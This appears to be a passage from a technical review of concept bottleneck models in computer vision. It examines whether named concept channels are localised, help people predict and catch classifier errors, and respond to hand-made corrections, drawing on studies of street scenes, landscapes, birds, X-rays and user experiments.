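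The improvement over the frozen version is good evidence that joint training did not weaken the link between the attributes and their names. The match with human agreement suggests that SIAM is about as close to the annotators as they are to each other. This is harder to interpret, because the annotators did not agree very closely, and for words like "rugged" there may be no firm answer. Average precision rises when an attribute is more common, so the higher score on landscapes than on SUN images doesn't mean that SIAM is better at landscapes.

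The locations of the attributes are less certain. Marcos and colleagues write that the maps are reasonable but often don't match the contents of the image, which they attribute to training without location labels. SIAM labeled a reflection in water as a road in one photograph and as ice in another, and it labeled the top of a phone booth as a road. Such errors affect the output because the rating multiplies each map by a template, position by position. Marcos and colleagues suggest adding segmentation maps to the training data.

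### Objects recovered from ScenarioNet

Scenarios have no labels to check against, so Daniels and Metaxas tested the object estimates computed from the predicted scenario scores using the table W. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, and averaged it over objects. The percentages in the results table are the minimum share of training images in which an object had to appear.

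| Method | SUN RGB-D, 1% (55 objects) | SUN RGB-D, 5% (16) | ADE20K, 1% (193) | ADE20K, 5% (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScenarioNet | 0.356 | 0.585 | 0.452 | 0.683 |
| VGG-16 trained on objects | 0.369 | 0.574 | 0.475 | 0.696 |
| YOLOv2 object detector | 0.442 | 0.633 | 0.379 | 0.587 |
| Random | 0.066 | 0.152 | 0.070 | 0.171 |

ScenarioNet scores within about 0.02 of a VGG-16 with one output per object, and slightly beats it in one column, even though it compresses the objects into 25 or 70 scenarios. Daniels and Metaxas think this is because scenarios capture context. Context is also a reason for caution, because a network can score well on lamps just from the furniture that usually surrounds them.

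Another experiment comes closer to testing whether ScenarioNet can distinguish objects that usually appear together. It used 500 random queries, each for images of a scene class that contain two given objects but not a third that usually accompanies them. On ADE20K, ScenarioNet and the object-trained VGG-16 both scored 0.799 for the relevance of the top five images. On SUN RGB-D, ScenarioNet scored 0.652 and VGG-16 0.686. However, an image that met the other three conditions got three quarters of the credit even if it contained the excluded object, so these scores don't show that ScenarioNet can make the distinction.

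### Whether detectors use the right part of the image

Most later concept bottleneck models also learn from labels for whole images. Such labels do not train a channel to respond to the right part of the picture rather than to something that reliably goes with it. For example, a channel for tail colour could rely on a bird's head, because the head can reveal the species and therefore the colour of the tail.

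Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out parts of the birds in CUB, the standard dataset for concept bottleneck models. Covering the part that a concept refers to changed its predicted value by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. One model still predicted the tail colour correctly when the tail was hidden. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, and the changes were 0.144 and 0.095. The model uses the right region more there, but 0.144 is still a small change for an object that is no longer visible.

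Correlated concepts are only part of the explanation. Raman and colleagues also trained networks on artificial pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently of the others. All the networks identified every shape correctly, but changes outside a shape's position could still shift the prediction for it by at least 0.4 on average, and by over 0.9 in the deepest networks. The researchers searched for the changes that would shift predictions most, so these figures reflect the worst case more than behavior on ordinary photographs.

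On CUB, the labels encourage models to infer concepts from the species rather than detect them in the image. Researchers usually give every image of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, these labels agree with what annotators saw in the individual images only about 82% of the time. A model whose concept accuracy is well above that must be predicting features typical of the species but not visible in the picture.

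The same audit restricted each concept score to a single patch of 33×33 pixels, so it is certain where the evidence came from. With species-wide labels, the best patch for a head concept lay near the head 80% of the time, but the best patch for a body concept lay near the body only 18% of the time. With labels for individual images, the figures were 59% and 46%. Tail and leg concepts were still poorly located, at 8% and 4%.

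The audit also tested a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a score. Blurring the relevant part lowered the score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes a similar deletion test for models without human concept labels, in which the models' scores kept 87–90% of their value.

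Alshami and colleagues compared six models that learn from human concept labels. Concept accuracy was mostly between 95% and 99%. They then used an attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a concept score, and measured the share of positive attribution inside the labelled region. That share was around 40% or less on CUB, about 16% on PartImageNet and about 5% on Pascal-Part. Smaller regions explain part of the decline, because attribution spread evenly over the image would score exactly the region's share of the area. Scores also depend on the attribution method. On CUB, one model scored 0.28 with one method and 0.65 with another.

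Another test, which does not use attribution, replaces one attribute of a bird in a synthetic image. The six models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is below chance. This fits the suspicion that they had memorised which attributes belong to which species.

Location labels appear to solve much of the problem. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, built a model that turns image features into concept maps with a 1×1 convolution, like the 2019 segmentation bottleneck, and averages each map into one score. During training, extra losses reward high values inside the labelled region and low values outside it, and penalise scores that fail to drop when the region is disturbed. Yan and colleagues count a hit if a window of 90×90 pixels around the attribution peak touches the right region. These are the results without and with the extra losses,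 in per cent:

| Dataset | Class accuracy | Concept precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part | 96.7 → 96.5 | 90.1 → 90.1 | 35.6 → 89.7 |
| CUB | 86.2 → 85.9 | 32.8 → 32.0 | 17.8 → 98.4 |
| CelebA (faces) | 40.9 → 41.2 | 73.4 → 73.2 | 64.8 → 99.9 |

The first two measures barely change while the hit rate changes enormously, so neither can show whether a detector responds to the right place. The best of twelve earlier models reached a hit rate of 56.2% on CUB. Models trained with region labels on only 5% of the training images beat the best earlier model on all six datasets that had such labels. The hit rates are generous, since the window covers about 16% of a standard 224×224 image and a peak beside the right part still counts.

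Losch and colleagues had location labels from the start, so their channels should be less prone to this fault than SIAM's. But each position in the deeper layers contains information from a wide area around it, so a channel can peak in the right place because of something nearby.

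## Whether the channels help people explain and catch errors

A channel that only roughly matches its name can still help someone notice a mistake. An unusually high "skin" value on a traffic sign would be a useful clue, even if the channel also responds to orange plastic. To test whether such clues work, researchers have to show people the concepts and measure how many of the model's errors those people can predict or correct. Bucher and colleagues did this in 2018 with a bottleneck made of sentences, the easiest kind to read.

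### A caption and ten questions

One system turns a photograph into text. A captioning network writes one sentence about the picture. A question generator then writes ten questions, using each answer to write the next question. An answering network answers them from the picture. An encoder compresses the caption, questions and answers into 512 numbers, which a classifier uses to predict the labels. The encoder and the classifier don't receive the picture.

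The training data came from Visual Dialog, which adds a human conversation of ten questions and answers to each captioned photograph from COCO. The captioning and answering networks learned from this text first. The question generator began by imitating the human questions, but in the last stage of training it learned only from errors on the final task, which changed the questions it asked. The word "color" appeared in 85% of conversations when the task was image search and 42% when it was labelling objects, while "how many" appeared in 81% and 39%. Words such as "eating" and "wearing", which can reveal food and clothes, were more common when the task was labelling objects.

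COCO has 80 object labels, and one photograph can have several of them. The score is mAP, the average precision for each label averaged over all 80.

| Input to the classifier | mAP |
|---|---|
| Image features | 61.1 |
| Generated caption | 51.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 49.9 |
| Generated caption, questions and answers | 56.0 |
| Image features and all the generated text | 64.2 |
| Human-written caption and answers | 72.2 |

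Replacing the image with generated text lowered the score by 5.1 points. The loss seems to come from errors and omissions in the generated text, because about eleven sentences from a person gave a much better score than the image features did (last row). However, the image features came from a VGG-19 network whose weights Bucher and colleagues kept frozen, so their score of 61.1 is not a demanding baseline.

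In image search, where each system ranked photographs by how similar their content was to a query photograph, the text bottleneck outperformed an earlier method that used image features. The score, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more credit for relevant images near the top of the list. Summarised over lists of 1 to 128 images, it was 79.9 for the text bottleneck, 72.7 for the earlier method, and 75.1 for the earlier method with generated captions added. But Bucher and colleagues defined relevance by the overlap between the words of human captions, which favours a system that represents images as words.

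### Predicting failures from the text

For the failure study, Bucher and colleagues showed people 1,000 random test images with the generated text. For each of the 80 labels, participants judged whether the text would lead the classifier to miss an object, report one that wasn't there, or get the label right. A linear detector also predicted the same three outcomes.

| | Actual errors | Flagged by people | of which correct | Flagged by detector | of which correct |
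|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | 614 | 379 | 308 | 490 | 250 |
| False objects | 588 | 485 | 213 | 530 | 180 |

People found 50% of the missed objects, and 81% of their flags were correct. They found only 36% of the false objects, and 44% of those flags were correct. Bucher and colleagues summarise this as people finding half of the failures with a precision of about 60%. That precision is right for the two kinds of error combined, but people found 43% of the errors, not half. The detector found 36% of all errors, and 42% of its flags were correct.

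People can predict the effect of an omission better than the effect of an invention. If the text leaves out a horse, the classifier can only infer it from the rest of the text, so the horse usually stays missing. But the classifier may not predict an object that the text mentions when it isn't in the picture.

The participants also saw the photograph, so they knew which objects were there. The study therefore tested whether people can predict the classifier's behaviour from its text when they already know the right answer. It doesn't show that the text helps them catch errors, because anyone who has the photograph and the predicted labels can compare the two directly. The study would have needed a group that saw only the photograph and the labels to measure the benefit of the text. A group that saw only the text would have shown whether contradictions in it are enough to reveal an error.

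Bucher and colleagues then discarded either the flagged labels or every image with a flagged label, and measured mAP on the rest. As a control, they discarded the same number of labels, choosing those about which the classifier was least confident.

| Method of rejection | mAP, rejecting labels | Share kept | mAP, rejecting images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 100% | 54.3 | 100% |
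| People | 84.2 | 96% | 86.1 | 53% |
| Detector | 79.8 | 93% | 81.7 | 49% |
| Low confidence | 66.1 | 93% | 73.5 | 49% |

(The 864 human flags are about 1% of the 80,000 judgements, so the 4% of labels rejected must be a different kind of average, which the paper doesn't explain.)

The detector improved mAP by 25.5 points, compared with 11.8 for the confidence threshold. This gain can't be credited to the text alone, because the detector's input also included the image. The image holds information that the classifier lacked, and adding it to the text had already raised classification from 56.0 to 64.2. A detector trained on the image alone might have done just as well.

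### Three patterns of error in street scenes

Losch and colleagues read the channels of their segmentation network themselves and didn't test it with other people. They used the version with a 70-concept bottleneck after the pyramid module, where the class of a pixel depends on only a 3×3 window of the bottleneck. They averaged each channel over the window, which gave 70 numbers per sample, and expressed each number in standard deviations from the channel's usual value.

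Losch and colleagues then grouped similar samples by agglomerative clustering, which starts with every sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. They followed the resulting tree from the top until each cluster had at most 150 samples, 90% of them with the same kind of outcome. For most error clusters, they also found the nearest cluster of correct predictions for the true class to see which channels differed.

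From these clusters they identified three patterns:

- **Misread features.** The network labelled construction beacons, which belong to the class "traffic sign", as people. The skin channel was more than four standard deviations above its usual value, probably because of the beacons' colour, and the foot channel was high too.
- **Conflicting evidence.** The network labelled a person standing between cars as a car. The person channels were active, but the car channels were higher on average, apparently because evidence had spread from the cars on either side.
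- **Missing evidence.** The network labelled a person in a doorway as part of the building. The leg, torso and foot channels were hardly active, although the legs were clearly visible, so the information may have been lost in the upstream layers.

The patterns suggest fixing misread skin with better training images for the skin detector, and missing legs with changes further upstream. With an ordinary PSPNet, an engineer would see only the wrong label in each case.

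The 70 concepts include no parts of traffic signs, which may also have contributed to the beacon error because there was no sign channel to outweigh the evidence for a person. The channel values don't reveal this gap. The foot channel also matches whole people about as well as feet, so an engineer might reasonably conclude from its high value that something about the beacon resembled a person, but not that the network had found a foot.

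Reading the channels gives only a hypothesis about the cause, which an engineer can test by changing the values. Losch and colleagues changed evidence by hand in another experiment, but they don't report lowering "skin" on the beacons to see whether the label became correct.

### How many images a pattern covers

An engineer would like to find errors that recur, and Losch and colleagues hoped that such patterns could lead to simple rules for preventing errors while the system is running. The supplement to their paper gives statistics for three classes:

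| | Person | Car | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error samples | 36,326 | 169,116 | 39,240 |
| Error clusters of more than two samples | 1,105 | 2,833 | 855 |
| Samples per cluster | 31.9 | 59.1 | 45.1 |
| Images per cluster | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

If the average is 1.3 images per cluster, at least about 70% of these clusters each come from a single image, so most are not patterns that recur across images. A typical cluster for "person" is then about 32 samples from one photograph, probably often from one object.

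The published examples fit this. The beacon cluster has 41 samples from 3 images, and the doorway cluster has 12 samples from one image. Another cluster, in which the network labelled a person's shadow on the road as a person, has 15 samples from one image. The largest cluster, people between cars, has 101 samples from 9 images.

The size limit accounts for part of this, because the procedure splits any group of more than 150 samples, even if they all show the same error. The three patterns are also broader than the clusters, since many clusters could share the same kind of fault. But Losch and colleagues don't report how many errors belong to each pattern, and they didn't write a rule from one set of images and test it on another. A rule for each "person" cluster would mean over a thousand rules, most of them based on one photograph. The paper's examples show that the channels can help explain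 individual errors after someone has found them.

### Estimating confidence from the channels

When a segmentation system is in use, nobody has the correct labels, so it needs some other sign that an output may be wrong. Losch and colleagues trained a small classifier for each of the 19 classes to estimate the probability that the class was present at a pixel. The classifiers' only input was the bottleneck's 630 channel values, which the segmentation network also used. One version was linear, and the other had a hidden layer of 350 units.

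They trained these classifiers on the coarsely labelled Cityscapes images after removing the pixels that the network had labelled wrongly. They then ranked all the pixels in the validation images by the estimated probability of the class that the network predicted. With the hidden layer, the network's predictions were 99% accurate for the top 76.3% of pixels.

This is less impressive than it may sound, because the network was already right on about 95% of all pixels. Even in the remaining quarter of the pixels, which contains most of the errors, the network must be right about 80% of the time, so flagging every pixel there as an error would be wrong about four times out of five.

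The baseline was the softmax margin, the difference between the network's two highest class probabilities. It requires no additional training or named concepts, and it ranked the pixels slightly better than the estimate from the channels. That estimate is also hard to interpret. Its inputs have names, but the hidden layer has 220,500 weights on those inputs for each class, too many for anyone to trace how a given estimate was produced.

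The estimates were better for classes with directly related concepts in the bottleneck than for classes without them. This is one kind of information that the named channels provided and the margin lacks, and it could help an engineer decide which concepts to add.

Neither measure is likely to catch the most troubling errors. In the beacon examples, the network predicted a person with near certainty, at softmax margins between 0.93 and 0.99. The separate classifiers probably make the same mistake, because they depend on the same high skin and foot values and learned only from pixels that the network had labelled correctly. Bucher and colleagues trained their detector on actual errors and also gave it the image, and it detected errors much better than the classifier's own confidence did.

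### Errors without a matching attribute

Marcos and colleagues also examined individual errors in SIAM, their network for rating landscapes. They chose the test photographs on which SIAM and an ordinary ResNet-50 disagreed most, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

In three of them, SIAM's rating was wrong and the attribute maps showed why. SIAM wrongly detected roads in a reflection and on a phone booth, which lowered the ratings, and ice on a lake, which raised the rating. Someone who noticed the false attribute could correctly guess whether the rating was too high or too low. This is easier than with the street-scene network because each attribute in SIAM adds its own contribution to the output.

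In three other photographs, SIAM made no obvious mistake in the attributes but still gave the wrong rating. One showed a vintage tram that people found attractive, but SIAM could represent it only with attributes such as "metal" and "transport", which usually lower the rating. A pleasant boat had the same problem. The third showed a landfill, where the positive contributions of "rugged" and "mountain" outweighed the dirtiness SIAM had detected. The ordinary network did better on all three, which Marcos and colleagues attribute to SIAM's fixed list of attributes.

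Inspecting the channels would not reveal these errors, since the tram is metal and the landfill is rugged. A person would have to look at the photograph and realise that no attribute represents the tram's charm, or that the landfill's dirtiness should count for more. Marcos and colleagues suggest that a method for discovering useful attributes could help fill gaps in the list.

### Studies with doctors and card players

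Many papers on concept bottlenecks report "human intervention" tests in which no people take part. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, describes a model that, like Bucher's, classifies an image from text. In its intervention test, the researchers automatically added the top-ranked concept of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points on the 20 classes with the most errors. A person using the model would not know the correct class in advance, so the gain doesn't predict how much a user would help.

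In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnose ten photographs as either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The doctors received a second opinion from a concept bottleneck model, based on 22 visual signs such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change each sign with a slider.

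The twelve doctors were right 78.3% of the time, while the model was right on 70% of these photographs. This doesn't show that the concepts helped, because no group worked without the model. The seven doctors who changed at least one concept were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the other five.

Doctors' diagnoses matched the model's original diagnosis on 65.6% of the photographs where they changed a concept and on 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped doctors adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy of 70%. But doctors may have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model. Agreeing with the model 70% of the time is also useful only if doctors agree on the photographs it diagnoses correctly.

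In a larger experiment, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model, and Furby and colleagues compared the players' moves with a published strategy guide. Some saw only the recommended move, and others also saw concepts such as the total value of their cards.

| | Move only | Move and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model | 78.1% | 81.4% |

The improvement from showing concepts was barely statistically significant. Letting players edit the concepts produced no significant further gain, and fewer than half of those who could edit did so. Each group had only 13 players, and Blackjack concepts have definite right answers, unlike "rugged" or "skin" in a photograph.

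Small studies are common in medicine too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found six studies of concept-based explanations with promising results. The largest used anatomical landmarks and image quality as explanations, which its 46 participants judged useful in 75% of cases. Another gave seven radiologists interactive concepts for reading prostate scans, and their scoring accuracy improved. Studies of the same task with heat maps of important pixels found no such benefit. However, the studies differed in design, and users can find an explanation useful without making fewer errors.

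### Phishing emails and sparrows

The largest test so far had 705 participants and included the control groups that the smaller studies lack. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to tell legitimate emails from fraudulent ones and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each participant judged ten items, and a concept bottleneck model with six concepts was right on eight of them. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

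Bogani and colleagues assigned people at random to four kinds of support. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement on emails came from the label, and adding concepts made no significant difference overall. For sparrows, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, while the label alone was not. But the difference between concepts and the label alone was not significant for sparrows either. Someone who accepted every label would have scored 80%, so even the best groups beat the model by only about three points.

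The model's mistakes are the more important test of whether concepts help people catch errors, and here the concepts helped people reject wrong answers. On emails the model had misclassified, people who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw fixed concepts.

The sparrow results are less encouraging. When the model was wrong, people with editable concepts were right 60% of the time. People without any support scored 73% overall and 74% on the birds that the model classified correctly, which implies roughly 69% on those it misclassified, give or take several points for rounding. The concepts therefore may not have helped people identify the misclassified birds. They mainly helped with birds that the model classified correctly, where accuracy rose from 74% to about 90%.

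Over a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, the editable group's accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. But people who choose to edit may be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out people who never edited made no difference for emails. However, careful people could gain more from concepts they can check by eye, such as a striped chest, than from vague ones, such as an email's "operational tone".

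Participants mostly edited concepts that the system had detected wrongly. They changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. But they left at least two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged in both tasks. Those who edited were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes.

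The study conditions favoured the sparrow model. Bogani and colleagues selected photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the concept labels by hand. They used only six concepts to avoid overloading people. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people prefer to see no more than 32 concepts. The street-scene network has 70 channels, each with a separate value at thousands of positions, and no user study has yet tested whether a driver or an engineer can use them to find the network's errors.

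## What happens when channels are changed by hand

An engineer who suspects that a high "skin" value made the network label a construction beacon as a person can test this by changing the channel's value. To remove evidence, researchers lower a concept's channels where the concept is present and check whether the matching output disappears. To add evidence, they raise the channels and check whether the matching output appears. To correct an error, they replace a wrong value with the true one and check whether the wrong output becomes right.

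Removing and adding evidence both test whether the output depends on a channel in the way its name suggests. Only correcting a channel's value shows that a person can repair a prediction. A network that stops predicting cars when its car channels are set to zero may still misclassify a beacon as a person after someone corrects the value of its skin channel.

### Removing buildings, cars and bicycles

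Losch and colleagues tested two of their street-scene networks, one with the 70 named channels after block 4 and the other with them after the pyramid module. To remove the evidence for one class at a time, they set every positive value in the channels related to that class to zero and reran the rest of the network. They regarded this as a sanity check, since most pixels of the class should get a different label if the network had learned a sensible link between concepts and classes.

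They began with a single photograph and removed the building concepts. Both networks stopped labelling the buildings as buildings and left nearly everything else unchanged. The network with the bottleneck after block 4 labelled the area "wall", which is a separate class in Cityscapes, and the one with the bottleneck after the pyramid module labelled it "sky".

They then repeated the test on the full Cityscapes validation set for four classes. These are the IoU scores, in per cent:

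| Bottleneck after | Concepts removed | Building | Wall | Car | Truck | Motorbike | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | None | 91.4 | 51.4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| Block 4 | Building | 0.0 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 70.4 |
| Block 4 | Car | 90.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Block 4 | Motorbike | 91.2 | 47.6 | 93.5 | 80.1 | 8.9 | 72.0 |
| Block 4 | Bicycle | 91.1 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
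| Pyramid | Building | 25.5 | 36.8 | 92.5 | 70.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 |
| Pyramid | Car | 90.3 | 48.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 | 56.4 | 73.5 |
| Pyramid | Motorbike | 90.8 | 50.3 | 93.2 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 73.0 |
| Pyramid | Bicycle | 90.9 | 49.2 | 93.1 | 71.2 | 32.8 | 39.1 |

At block 4, the targeted class always falls below 10%, and buildings and cars disappear completely. The damage is also fairly specific. Building stays above 90% whenever the removed concepts belong to a vehicle, so the network isn't failing merely because its internal values were changed.

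After the pyramid module, the targeted classes keep between 22% and 39%, so the remaining channels must still supply some evidence for them. The brick, stone and glass channels could do this for buildings if they were left unchanged, but the paper doesn't list which channels counted as related to each class.

The table has only one row of scores without removal, although it covers two different networks. That row probably belongs to the block 4 network. In the network with the bottleneck after the pyramid module, removing bicycle-related concepts leaves the truck score at about 71%, so the score was probably near 71% before any removal. If so, removing the car concepts lowered the truck score by about 43 points, rather than the 53 points implied by comparison with the table's single row.

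### Why other classes fell too

Some classes lost most of their score although nobody had targeted them. Removing the bicycle concepts at block 4 lowered motorbike from 63.2% to 11.6%, and removing the car concepts lowered truck from 81.1% to 5.6%.

Shared parts are one likely reason. Losch and colleagues note that handlebars and wheels are found on both bicycles and motorbikes. Each vehicle has its own wheel channel, but a bicycle-wheel detector probably also responds to motorbike wheels, and the downstream layers can use it to recognise both vehicles. Trucks have only two channels of their own, wheel and windshield, so the network may recognise them partly through the channels for car doors and headlights. Similarly, the only channel named "wall" is for a part of a building, and it was presumably set to zero with the others.

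The scores could also fall simply because IoU counts false labels as well as missed ones, so a rare class scores low when the network mislabels a common class as the rare one. Suppose there are 3 wall pixels for every 100 building pixels. If the network still finds all the wall pixels but now labels every building pixel as wall too, the IoU for wall is 3/103, or 2.9%. That is close to the 2.8% in the table, even though the network in this example is no worse at recognising walls.

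The single photograph supports this explanation. Its buildings became wall at block 4 but sky after the pyramid module, where the wall score fell much less. Cars turning into trucks could have the same effect on the truck score. Counting which labels replaced which would show how much each explanation contributes, but the paper reports only IoU.

### What zero means

Setting a channel to zero removes a concept only if zero means "absent", which the detectors' training doesn't guarantee. The softmax loss depends only on the differences between channels, not their common level. If every part channel were 10 higher, the concept prediction would be the same, but zero would be far below anything the downstream layers normally receive. If they were all 10 lower, a car-door value of 4 would become −6. The removal procedure changes only positive values, so it would leave this one unchanged, although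 the door would be as visible as before.

The real values probably lie between these extremes. Each training step raises some channels and lowers others by amounts that cancel out, so the average over a group should stay about where the random initial weights set it, presumably near zero. A value of zero would then mean "average for this group". On a car door, the eyebrow channel should be well below zero, and a car-door channel set to zero would still count as weak evidence for a door.

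This is an inference from the training objective, not something Losch and colleagues measured. It hardly weakens the block 4 result, where buildings vanished entirely, but it makes the 25.5% after the pyramid module harder to interpret. The remaining buildings could still be labelled because of other channels or because the removal was incomplete.

Koh and colleagues faced a similar problem with their bird classifier, whose concept values also have no fixed scale. They set a concept to the 5th percentile of its values over the training images to mark it as absent, and to the 95th to mark it as present. They acknowledge that these percentiles are somewhat arbitrary, but using them keeps each edited value within the range the downstream layers were trained on.

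### Adding evidence

In their introduction, Losch and colleagues ask whether "adding this semantic evidence" could flip a wrong result to the correct label, but their experiments only remove evidence. For the person in a doorway, for example, they don't report raising the missing leg, torso and foot values to see whether the person appeared.

They warn that calculating which changes would fix a label can produce adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a network without looking meaningfully different to a person. If an arbitrary change to 70 channels flips a label, we learn little about how legs or feet affect that label.

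Bucher and colleagues edited the text in their sentence bottleneck during an image search. They changed two of the generated answers about the query picture, replacing zebras with cows and increasing the number of animals by one. They then showed which pictures the system returned. Text is convenient to edit because anyone can write "cows" without knowing what numerical value stands for a cow. The example illustrates how a user might steer a search, but it doesn't test whether edits repair mistakes, because it is a single case without a score and the original answers weren't necessarily wrong.

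*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests added evidence on a larger scale, using the full ImageNet and CUB test sets. For each image, the researchers raised the value of every concept that the labels listed as present, by an amount based on the 90th percentile of positive concept values. They report a benefit and say it depends on the match between channels and concept names that the model learned in training. The result shows what reliable extra evidence can do, but because the edits needed the concept labels, it doesn't show what a user without them would achieve.

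Removing and adding concepts can also measure how many of them an answer depends on. Alshami and colleagues rank a model's concepts by how much they expect the true class's score to change when each one is masked. They then remove the concepts in that order, or start from an empty bottleneck and add them back. If accuracy falls quickly during removal and recovers quickly during addition, a few concepts provide most of the evidence. The procedure doesn't correct any concept values, so it can't show whether the model's mistakes are repairable.

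### Correcting values with known answers

Setting a concept's value to zero can remove good evidence or misleading evidence, depending on whether the original value was right. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) gives an example of each from a video classifier. Setting "bow" to zero changed a correct answer to "run". In another clip, the model wrongly predicted that someone was pretending to scoop something up. Setting a misleading "pouring" value to zero in the first part of the clip corrected the prediction to real scooping.

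Koh and colleagues systematically measured the effect of corrections, using knee X-rays and images of birds. The X-ray set has 36,369 images from 4,172 patients. The model predicts ten signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then uses them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. A program, not a radiologist, replaced predicted signs with the values recorded in the dataset, starting with the signs that had helped most on separate validation images. Correcting two signs reduced the root-mean-square error of the grade from over 0.4 points to about 0.3.

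The effect of corrections depended on how the model was trained. In the independent version, the downstream part learned from the true concept values. In the joint version, the whole network trained together, and the downstream part learned from the predicted values. Without corrections, the independent version had a slightly higher RMSE than the joint version (0.435 against 0.418). With all ten signs corrected, it had a lower RMSE, because its downstream part then received the kind of values it had learned from.

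Two further variants show that good predictions don't guarantee useful corrections. A joint model that gave the concept labels very little weight in training got slightly worse when the true concept values replaced its predicted ones. Replacing the three-layer downstream part with a single linear layer made corrections less effective, although accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues can't explain this. It is inconvenient for designs like SIAM, whose output is easy to read because the last step is linear.

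On the bird photographs, they corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour channels. They chose the groups at random and had to correct several to produce a large gain. They also tried a joint model whose downstream part received probabilities between 0 and 1, which a person can edit directly without choosing a percentile. Corrections worked better on this model, but its error without them was 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

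In both tests, the "true" concept values partly reveal the answer. All birds of a species share the same attribute labels, so a correction gives the model the typical attributes of the right species, even if the bird pictured looks different. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic for this reason and because real experts make mistakes. Radiologists use the ten knee signs directly when they assign the grade. For patients who never had a high grade in either knee, nobody had assessed eight of the signs, and the dataset used here records them as zero. Correcting those signs to zero therefore also gives the model evidence that the grade is low.

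### When perfect corrections fail

In real datasets, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the model, the labels or the list of concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoided this by drawing cartoon robots whose type follows a known rule about their body parts. They trained models on different concept lists and then corrected the concepts with the true values, with a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time, or with a large language model looking at the picture. These are the accuracies of the standard bottleneck model, in per cent, with no limit on the number of corrections:

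| Concepts | Uncorrected | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the actual rule | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Found from a sample of robots | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 68.4 | 58.7 | 49.9 |

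An ordinary network without concepts scored 88%. Only the bottleneck with exactly the right concepts beat it, and only after corrections.

The concept list found from a sample covered six types of foot, but 40% of the test robots had a type that was missing from the sample. For these robots every foot concept was correctly "absent", so the model could not represent whether their feet were pointed or flat. With every concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. The street-scene vocabulary similarly has no concepts for parts of traffic signs. Lowering "skin" on a beacon might stop the network from predicting a person, but there is no sign channel to raise.

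The models in the last three rows, which used the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues, got worse even when given the true values. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the drop to leakage, because overwriting a value also destroys any other information it carried. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for why some jointly trained models lose accuracy partway through a series of corrections, and *Chat-CBM* (2025) gives it for poor results on the PBC dataset.

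*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that when a model's output depends more on its concepts, correct edits help more and wrong edits do more harm. A model can also respond well to corrections without being a bottleneck. The network in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) has an extra path around the concepts, yet it exceeded 90% accuracy on a version of CUB with an incomplete concept list once all the listed concepts were correct.

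### Choosing which values to correct

When the simulated expert in the robot test could correct one concept per robot, it raised the accuracy of the model with the right concepts from 84.5% to 88.6%. With no limit on corrections, accuracy rose only to 86.0%, presumably because the expert is wrong a fifth of the time and so also overwrites correct values.

It also matters which concepts the corrector gets wrong. The language model answered about 80% of the questions correctly too, but its answers about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were only guesses. On the two concept lists where true values helped, the simulated expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model achieved only 11%. For a street-scene network, an engineer's overall accuracy would matter less than their accuracy on the few channels that cause the errors.

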